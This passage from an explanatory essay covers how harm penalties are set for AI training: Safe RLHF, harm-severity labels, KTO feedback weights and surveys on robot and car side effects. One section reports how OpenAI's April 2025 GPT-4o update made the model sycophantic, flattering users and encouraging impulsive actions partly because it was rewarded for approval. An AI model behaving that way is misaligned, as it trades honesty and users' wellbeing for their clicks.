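After the first update, an answer with one more unit of cost needs 1.08 more units of reward to be worth giving, but after the second it needs only 1.04. The adjustment is slower when λ is small. At λ = 0.1, an average cost 2 above the limit would raise the weight by only 0.8%, compared with 8% at λ = 1.

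Here the designer chooses a limit on harm and training finds the weight that meets it, whereas a designer who fixes the weight must accept whatever amount of harm results. If someone doubled every cost and the limit, the model could behave exactly as before with half the weight, so the arbitrary scale of the costs matters less. The designer must still choose the limit, and −3 has no everyday meaning. The nearest interpretation is that people would mark an answer with a cost of −3 unsafe about 5% of the time, if the cost model's probabilities are accurate.

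A limit on the average also lets very safe answers make up for harmful ones. Nine answers with a cost of −6 and one with a cost of 20 average −3.4, which is within the limit. Dai and colleagues first wrote their objective with a limit on every answer, but replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee the stricter version.

### Results from 2023 and later changes

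Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Before the second and third rounds, researchers wrote new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. On a separate set of test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Elo ratings from human comparisons imply that the final model would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

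They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as the adjustable weight, λ. The reason isn't clear, because a fixed weight close to the value where λ settles should produce much the same trade-off. Changing the weight as the model improves may help, or the best fixed weight may lie between 2 and 5, where they tested none.

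Later methods change how the limit works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average, making it harder for many safe answers to offset a few terrible ones. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off when the model generates an answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, while *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the adjustable weight and extends the approach to models that handle both images and text.

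Dai and colleagues trained only on conversations with a single question and answer. A model that acts through software tools can cause side effects in the original sense, for instance by deleting a file it was not asked to touch. An annotator who reads only the final answer might not notice the deletion, so the cost model would need labels on the actions or their consequences.

### Three levels of harm

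The cost model learns an order from comparisons, but people can also grade harm directly. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 265,000 question-answer pairs in which annotators gave each unsafe pair one of three severity levels. The dataset covers 19 categories of harm, and the examples in the table come from one of them, privacy violations.

| Level | Impact | Response needed | Example |
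|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social impact, within the law | Simple personal measures | Revealing a friend's contact details by accident |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death | Government or professional help | Disclosing people's health records |
| Severe | Very serious harm to groups | National or international resources | Leaking millions of sensitive records |

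These levels combine the number of victims, the legality of the act and the resources needed to respond, so they differ from severity to the person affected. An individual's death can be rated moderate, because only harm to groups is rated severe. Cruelty to a single animal of an unprotected species is rated minor if it has little social impact. A designer who converted the levels into penalties would adopt this view of harm.

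They also leave room for disagreement. In one example from the annotators' guidelines, a pupil asks how to punish a classmate by force, and the model recommends beating him with an iron rod. The guidelines call this minor because the injuries are unlikely to threaten his life. But such an attack is illegal, and the definitions put moderate injuries at the moderate level.

Ji and colleagues had found in earlier work that annotators were inconsistent even after extensive training. They therefore had GPT-4 suggest and explain a label, and the 28 annotators used its analysis to refine their own judgements. GPT-4 and human inspectors then checked samples and returned batches with too many errors.

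Agreement between pairs of groups ranged from 82.3%, for GPT-4 and the crowdworkers, to 88.2%, for the project manager and the researchers. These figures cover the annotation in general, so agreement on severity alone could be lower. They are also not corrected for chance agreement, and people who have seen the same GPT-4 suggestion are likely to agree more often than people who judge independently.

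The levels were mainly used to train a moderation system, which screens conversations for harmful content. It classified answers as safe or unsafe with 93% accuracy and assigned severity with 85% accuracy, but its performance varied between levels.

| Level | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Moderate | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Severe | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

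Precision is the share of the system's verdicts at a severity level that were correct, and recall is the share of real cases at that level that it found. The system missed more than half of the minor cases, but the published error rates imply that minor cases made up only about 3% of the test data, so they hardly affected overall accuracy. It missed 36% of the severe cases but recognised 94% of all unsafe answers, so it probably graded many of the missed severe cases too low instead of passing them as safe.

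Ji and colleagues trained their language models on comparisons and safe-or-unsafe labels, as in Safe RLHF, and did not directly use severity levels. Their models beat models trained on the BeaverTails data more than 80% of the time, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This result favors the new dataset, but it doesn't show that grading harm made the language models safer.

In a separate check, Ji and colleagues asked people to rate the safety of answers on a graded scale, where 3 or lower meant unsafe, and compared the ratings with the cost model's scores. Answers with worse ratings had higher costs, and a cost of zero fell between ratings of 3 and 4. This suggests that a cost model trained on comparisons and binary labels can recover the order of a graded scale and the position of its safety boundary.

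The cost model could include severity levels if it had more boundaries. In addition to the imaginary answer at zero, it could have one on the border between minor and moderate harm, with a cost of b, and another between moderate and severe harm. A label of "moderate" would then indicate a cost between these two boundaries. Training would estimate b from the labels and comparisons, so developers would not have to choose penalties of 5 and 10 in advance, though they would still need a limit or a weight.

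Where people draw the lines also depends on their instructions. *CourtGuard* (2026) reassessed answers from this dataset using different safety rules and found that some labels flipped. Most of the flipped labels were on borderline answers that neutrally stated facts someone could misuse. New rules would move the zero point on the cost scale even if the answers and their likely consequences stayed the same.

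### Unequal weights for thumbs up and thumbs down

Companies that run chatbots receive much simpler feedback from users, who can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed how to train a language model directly on these verdicts, without comparisons or a separate reward model. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and weigh losses more heavily.

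Let r be the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began, and let z be a reference value based on how far the model's answers in general have shifted. KTO maximises the average of

λ_D · σ(β(r − z)) for desirable answers,

λ_U · σ(β(z − r)) for undesirable answers.

Training therefore makes approved answers more probable and disapproved ones less probable. β controls how quickly the effect levels off, while λ_D and λ_U are the weights for approved and disapproved examples. Since σ is between 0 and 1, no example can improve the training objective by more than its weight.

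Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting each desirable example by λ_D and each undesirable one by λ_U, so that the total weight of the desirable examples is 1 to 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. With 900 thumbs up, 100 thumbs down and λ_D set to 1, λ_U would be between 6 and 9. They add that a higher λ_U, in this case above 9, may work better when avoiding bad answers matters more, as with toxic language.

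The balance between λ_D and λ_U can matter a lot. In one experiment with λ_U fixed at 1, the model solved 53.5% of a set of school maths problems when λ_D was 1, but 47.0% when it was 0.5 and 43.0% when it was 2. These scores measure ability, so we can't use them to determine which weights would best prevent harm.

KTO gives every thumbs-down the same weight, λ_U, whether the complaint is about a wrong date or dangerous medical advice, so the weights don't represent severity. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that, for a simple yes-or-no classifier, KTO reduces to a variant of logistic regression with different weights for the two classes. Raising λ_U strengthens the effect of every complaint on training, including trivial ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving extreme scores more weight when graded feedback is available, but leave the design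 of such methods to future work.

KTO also gives little weight to examples that strongly contradict the model. If β(r − z) is 5 for a disapproved answer, meaning that training has made the answer much more probable than it was under the reference model, the example has about a 38th of the influence it would have at zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because such an example may be mislabelled, but they warn that the model may also fail to learn from feedback that is correct but hard to learn. This could happen with a rare, serious harm that training has made more probable.

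The method matched or outperformed training on comparisons for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. But the experiments mostly used existing comparisons, relabelling the preferred answer as desirable and the other as undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this a naive assumption. Real users choose when to click and may do so for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

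OpenAI had a public failure with this kind of feedback when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update of 25 April made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

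One of the changes was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An example with invented scores shows how this can happen even if the primary reward stays the same.

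| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total at weight 0.3 | Total at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.5 |

The flattering answer gets the higher total reward once the weight on the thumbs reward exceeds 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Below that weight, the thumbs reward doesn't change which of the two answers scores higher. Approval can therefore look harmless when developers test it at a low weight, but cause problems when they raise the weight or combine it with other changes that favour the same answers.

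OpenAI has not published the actual weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have contributed. So the case doesn't show that thumbs data alone would have caused the problem.

Giving more weight to thumbs-down clicks, as KTO allows, would probably not have solved the flattery problem. People often liked the flattering answers, so many of the harmful answers would have received a thumbs-up or no click. Approval could therefore reward the damage, whereas a lenient owner's approval in the box-pushing example only hides mild damage.

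The tests before release had a similar weakness, because OpenAI checked a model trained partly on approval by measuring approval again. It tried the update on a small number of users, whose clicks, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response.

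OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction could reveal harm that people recognise only later, such as the result of an impulsive decision, but it would be harder to tell which answer was responsible. Harm to anyone other than the user could still go unreported.

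## How much damage people say they will accept: the vacuum-cleaner and car surveys

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked what a system did. To choose a weight or a slack, a designer also needs to know how much damage people would accept to get a job done. The most direct way to find out is to ask. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, surveyed people about a household robot and a self-driving car. Most respondents said they would tolerate minor side effects, but their answers are hard to turn into a penalty.

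### Two surveys on Mechanical Turk

The researchers recruited 500 people for a preliminary questionnaire about their English and their familiarity with AI. They then invited 300 people aged over 30 to the main surveys, citing earlier evidence that this age group is less likely to cheat on paid questionnaires. They discarded incomplete responses and any that took less than a minute, which left 180 for each survey. Saisubramanian gave the number as 183 in the 2021 talk, but three extra answers would change any of the percentages by less than two points.

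The household robot sprays water on the wall while it cleans the floor. The car drives fast through potholes, which makes the ride bumpy, and brakes so hard at stop signs that it jolts its passengers.

| Answer | Household robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the effect | 76.7% | 87.8% (bumps), 57.2% (hard braking) |
| Mean tolerance score, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Tolerance score of 3 or more | 66.1% | 75.0% |
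| Trust is unaffected | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Trust may fall if the effects continue | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| Would install something to prevent the effect | 74.5% | 92.5% |
| Would pay for it, among those willing to install it | 64.4% (for $10) | 62.0% (for $50) |

With 180 respondents, the shares in the first row have a sampling error of about plus or minus 5 to 7 percentage points. A more serious limitation is that respondents did not have to experience a wet wall or a bumpy ride. Most had probably never ridden in a self-driving car, so they had to imagine the ride they were judging.

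The side effects in the surveys are also fairly mild. In their overview of the field, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and spread them around the house, and another in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The hair problem became known only after the manufacturer began selling the machines in Asia. A survey can measure tolerance only for side effects its designers have thought of.

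### Bumps and hard braking

The clearest result is that 158 of the 180 respondents would tolerate bumps from the car, but only 103 would tolerate hard braking. So at least 55 people would accept the bumps but not the hard braking. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call hard braking the more severe effect and conclude that tolerance depends on severity.

The threshold model with noise lets us estimate how much worse hard braking is than the bumps. If we treat unwillingness to tolerate an effect as disapproval, 12.2% disapproved of the bumps and 42.8% of the braking. With the formula h − τ = n · ln(p/(1 − p)), the bumps are 1.97n below the threshold and the braking is 0.29n below it, so hard braking is worse by about 1.7n. Here n mostly reflects how much people differ from each other.

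The ratio between the severity of hard braking and that of the bumps is unknown, as it was for the scraped wall and the dirty rug. If the threshold τ is 3n, hard braking is 2.6 times as bad as the bumps, but if τ is 10n, it is 1.2 times as bad. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also ran a driving simulation that gave a penalty of 2 for driving fast through a shallow pothole and 5 for a deep one, which might damage the car. They did not derive these penalties from the survey answers, and could not have done so.

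The difference may also not be due to severity. Potholes are part of the road, and human drivers hit them too. A car that can't stop gently at a stop sign seems badly designed, and respondents may have refused to tolerate it for that reason, even if the jolt bothered them no more than a bump. Others may have worried about being hit from behind, although the survey was meant to cover only effects that weren't dangerous.

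To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the effect the same and change only its cause. They could tell one group that the car jolts its passengers because of the road surface, and another that it jolts them because of how it brakes. They could also vary whether the car can avoid the jolt. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest in their overview that users may accept a system as it is once they recognise that its side effects are unavoidable, and such a survey would test that suggestion.

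### Tolerating damage and wanting to prevent it

Someone who tolerates a side effect may still want the robot to avoid it. In the car survey, 87.8% of respondents would tolerate the bumps and 92.5% would install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed. At least 80% must therefore have given both answers. In the household survey, at least 51% would both tolerate the spray and cover the surface with a protective sheet.

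The two answers are consistent because they involve different alternatives. Suppose a robot saves its owner 30 minutes of cleaning but wets a wall, which the owner considers as bad as 5 minutes of extra work. The owner would accept the wet wall rather than have no robot, since 5 is less than 30. But if waiting 2 more minutes for the robot to finish would keep the wall dry, the owner would rather wait, since 2 is less than 5. The owner's willingness to tolerate the damage shows only that they consider it less bad than 30 minutes of work. To set the robot's slack, a designer needs to know whether they consider it as bad as 1 minute of work or 20.

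Saisubramanian and colleagues say the slack typically depends on the user's preferences and general tolerance of side effects. Users with higher tolerance scores should usually get less slack, not more, because someone who hardly minds a wet wall has little reason to wait for the robot to avoid it.

The framework that Saisubramanian and Zilberstein present alongside the survey separates the slack, δ_A, from δ_D, the largest penalty for side effects that the person will accept before changing the environment. In simulated driving, the researchers varied δ_A from 0 to 25% of the best task value and δ_D from 0 to 25% of the original penalty. Raising δ_A reduced damage most effectively. They chose these ranges themselves, and a score of 3.17 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any percentage of either quantity.

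### Scores from 1 to 5

The tolerance scores are harder to interpret than a yes or no, though they look more informative. In the household survey, 138 people said they would tolerate the spray, but only 119 gave a score of 3 or more. At least 19 people therefore said they would tolerate it but scored their tolerance at 1 or 2. For them, a low score meant something like "I would put up with it, but I wouldn't like it".

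The driving survey has one score for the whole domain, although the car has two faults. 135 respondents scored 3 or more but only 103 would tolerate hard braking, so at least 32 people with a middling or high score rejected it. A designer who relied on the score would miss their objection. The mean score was 0.11 higher for the car than for the robot, a difference well within the margin of error.

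The variation between people is more useful than the means. The confidence interval for the household robot implies a standard deviation of about 1.35, close to the 1.41 that would result if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the five scores. So people disagreed widely about the same wet wall, and a penalty based on the average answer would suit few of them. This supports the view of Saisubramanian and colleagues that a penalty has to depend on the individual user. But some of the variation may come from how people use the scale, and a single question can't separate this from real differences in tolerance.

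### Accepting a longer route

The survey question closest to slack was whether people would accept somewhat worse task performance, such as a longer route, to avoid side effects. Saisubramanian said in the talk that people were "generally willing", more so for the car than for the household robot, but gave no percentages. Saisubramanian's explanation was that human drivers also take longer routes to avoid bumpy roads.

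If people had considered only the delay, we might expect the opposite result, because a passenger has to sit through every extra minute of a car journey, whereas a vacuum cleaner can work while its owner is out. But the passenger also feels each bump, and a detour may sound more natural for a car than for a machine that cleans a single room.

The pothole sensor limits the car's speed, so the 92.5% of respondents who would install it seem to accept some delay. They didn't know how much, so their answers show that most people would accept a slack above zero, but not how large it could be.

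To get a slack from a survey question, researchers have to state both the delay and the damage. For example, they could ask, "Your car can take a road with three potholes and give you a bumpy ride, or take a smooth road and arrive 4 minutes later. Which should it take?" They would assign the delay at random, like the prices in the Alaskan survey. The table shows some invented answers.

| Extra time on the smooth road | Share who choose the smooth road |
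|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% |
| 2 minutes | 65% |
| 4 minutes | 40% |
| 8 minutes | 15% |

The share of passengers who want the smooth road falls from 65% when it adds 2 minutes to 40% when it adds 4, and linear interpolation puts the 50% point at 3.2 minutes. A slack of 3.2 minutes would therefore suit the median passenger. However, the car would take the smooth road when it adds 2 minutes, against the wishes of 35% of passengers, and would not take it when it adds 4 minutes, although 40% would want it. The designer could set a slack for each owner by asking them two or three questions.

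This survey would need more people than the original. With 180 respondents divided between four delays, each group would have only 45 people, so a share of 65% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The researchers should also ask some people about two smooth roads of different lengths. If a tenth of them chose the longer one anyway, perhaps because they misread the question, the other results would need correcting.

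A second version with six potholes would test whether a fixed slack is the right model. If the median limit doubled to 6.4 minutes, people would be willing to give up about 1.1 minutes for each pothole avoided, and a weight would describe their preferences better. If the limit stayed at 3.2 minutes, a fixed slack would fit the answers, but respondents might only have ignored the number of potholes. People in the mall survey gave much the same answer for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. Asking each person about both roads would make the difference harder to overlook.

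### Ten dollars for a protective sheet

The surveys give a rough value for damage in dollars, though not in minutes. Of the people willing to use a protective sheet, 64.4% would pay $10 for one if the manufacturer didn't supply it, or about 48% of all respondents. For the car, 62.0% would buy the $50 sensor. If that percentage also refers only to people willing to install one, it is about 57% of all respondents.

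All respondents saw the same price for each product and answered yes or no. The median respondent would pay roughly $10 for the sheet and probably more than $50 for the sensor, though sampling error alone could put the true median for the sheet on either side of $10. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein conclude that many users will pay as long as the cost is affordable compared with the price of the system. The answers show that many people would pay these amounts, but with only one price per product, they don't show how demand changes with price.

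In the researchers' framework, a person chooses the change ω to the environment that has the greatest utility,

U(ω) = (penalty before the change − penalty after it) − cost of the change,

with the cost and the penalty in the same units. In their simulated room, each push of the box over the rug has a penalty of 5. Removing the rug costs 0.4 per unit of area and covering it costs 0.2. If the robot makes three pushes over a rug of 10 units, the penalty is 15 and either change reduces it to zero. Covering the rug has a utility of 15 − 2 = 13 and removing it has a utility of 15 − 4 = 11, so the person covers it.

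We can also use the same formula in reverse to infer a penalty from a purchase. Someone who pays $10 for a sheet presumably expects it to prevent at least $10 worth of damage over its lifetime. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein note that a cost can be spread over the robot's repeated runs. If the owner expects the sheet to last for 200 cleans, keeping the wall dry is worth at least 5 cents per clean. If the owner would also pay 1 cent for the robot to finish a minute sooner, avoiding the spray is worth at least 5 extra minutes of the robot's time.

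That calculation depends on several assumptions about the owner. As in the Alaskan survey, people may also refuse to pay for reasons unrelated to the damage, such as doubting that the sheet will work, or they may overstate what they would pay because they don't actually have to pay it.

Slack can also be unnecessary if the owner is willing to change the room. If the owner covers or removes the rug, the robot can follow its original route without dirtying the rug. In simulated box pushing with zero slack, the researchers found a change that prevented all the damage after the person had seen at most five of the robot's runs, even when the robot could not have avoided the damage on its own. An owner who will put down a sheet may not need the robot to take a detour, and a penalty inferred from how long that owner will wait could be much too low for someone who can't change the room.

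### Trust that depends on improvement

About half the respondents in each survey said the side effects wouldn't change their trust in the system's abilities. Another 34.4% in the robot survey and 42.8% in the car survey said their trust might fall if the system didn't reduce the effects over time. That leaves 13.3% and 6.7%, who presumably chose the other option Saisubramanian listed in the talk, that they did not trust the system to be capable. The talk shows the car's results only for the bumpy ride, so trust in a car that brakes too hard may be lower.

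People in the middle group expect the robot to learn, so they might accept a wet wall in the first week but object to the same wet wall six months later. A robot that assumes a fixed threshold would then overestimate how bad a wet wall is. Similarly, people in the dog-training study gave poor ratings to a dog that kept taking the same needlessly long route.

A single survey can't show how fast tolerance changes with use, because respondents had no history with the system. Researchers could ask about the same effect after one week, one month and one year of use. If people became less tolerant each time, a designer could treat early approval as provisional and ask again later.

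### After people have seen a mistake

In the forecasting experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people had to choose between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.

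Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* also had something at stake, because they chose whether to tie their incentives to the algorithm's future predictions or the human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make predictions were less likely to choose it, even over an inferior human forecaster, and so gave up some of their expected reward. In the side-effect surveys, respondents risked nothing by saying that their trust would be unaffected.

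People reacted differently to the same mistake depending on who made it. An owner may similarly forgive a human cleaner for a wet wall but stop using a robot that does the same thing. If the robot learns its penalty from the owner's disapproval, the penalty will reflect this lower opinion of machines as well as the severity of the damage. That penalty could still be useful to a manufacturer who wants people to keep the robot, but it would be misleading when comparing the wet wall with damage from another source.

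In the talk, Saisubramanian cited the 2015 research to support the claim that users may abandon a system because of side effects, even if it outperforms humans at its task. This is plausible, but the forecasting experiments didn't test it. A bad forecast is a failure at the task itself, whereas a robot that sprays the wall has still cleaned the floor. Owners might also become more tolerant with experience if the water dries without leaving a mark.

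A later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. A household robot could offer such control through a setting for how far it may go out of its way to avoid damage. The setting people chose would also be a direct measure of slack, from those who have to wait for the robot and live with any damage to the wall.

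A field trial could compare this measure with what people say. Owners would first answer questions about wet walls and delays, then live for some weeks with a robot that occasionally sprays the wall. Half could adjust the setting, and the researchers would record how they used it and how many people in each half stopped using the robot. The starting value should vary randomly between households, because many owners will leave the setting where they find it. If owners who started at 2 minutes and owners who started at 10 all kept their starting values, the researchers could infer little from the setting about how much they minded the damage.
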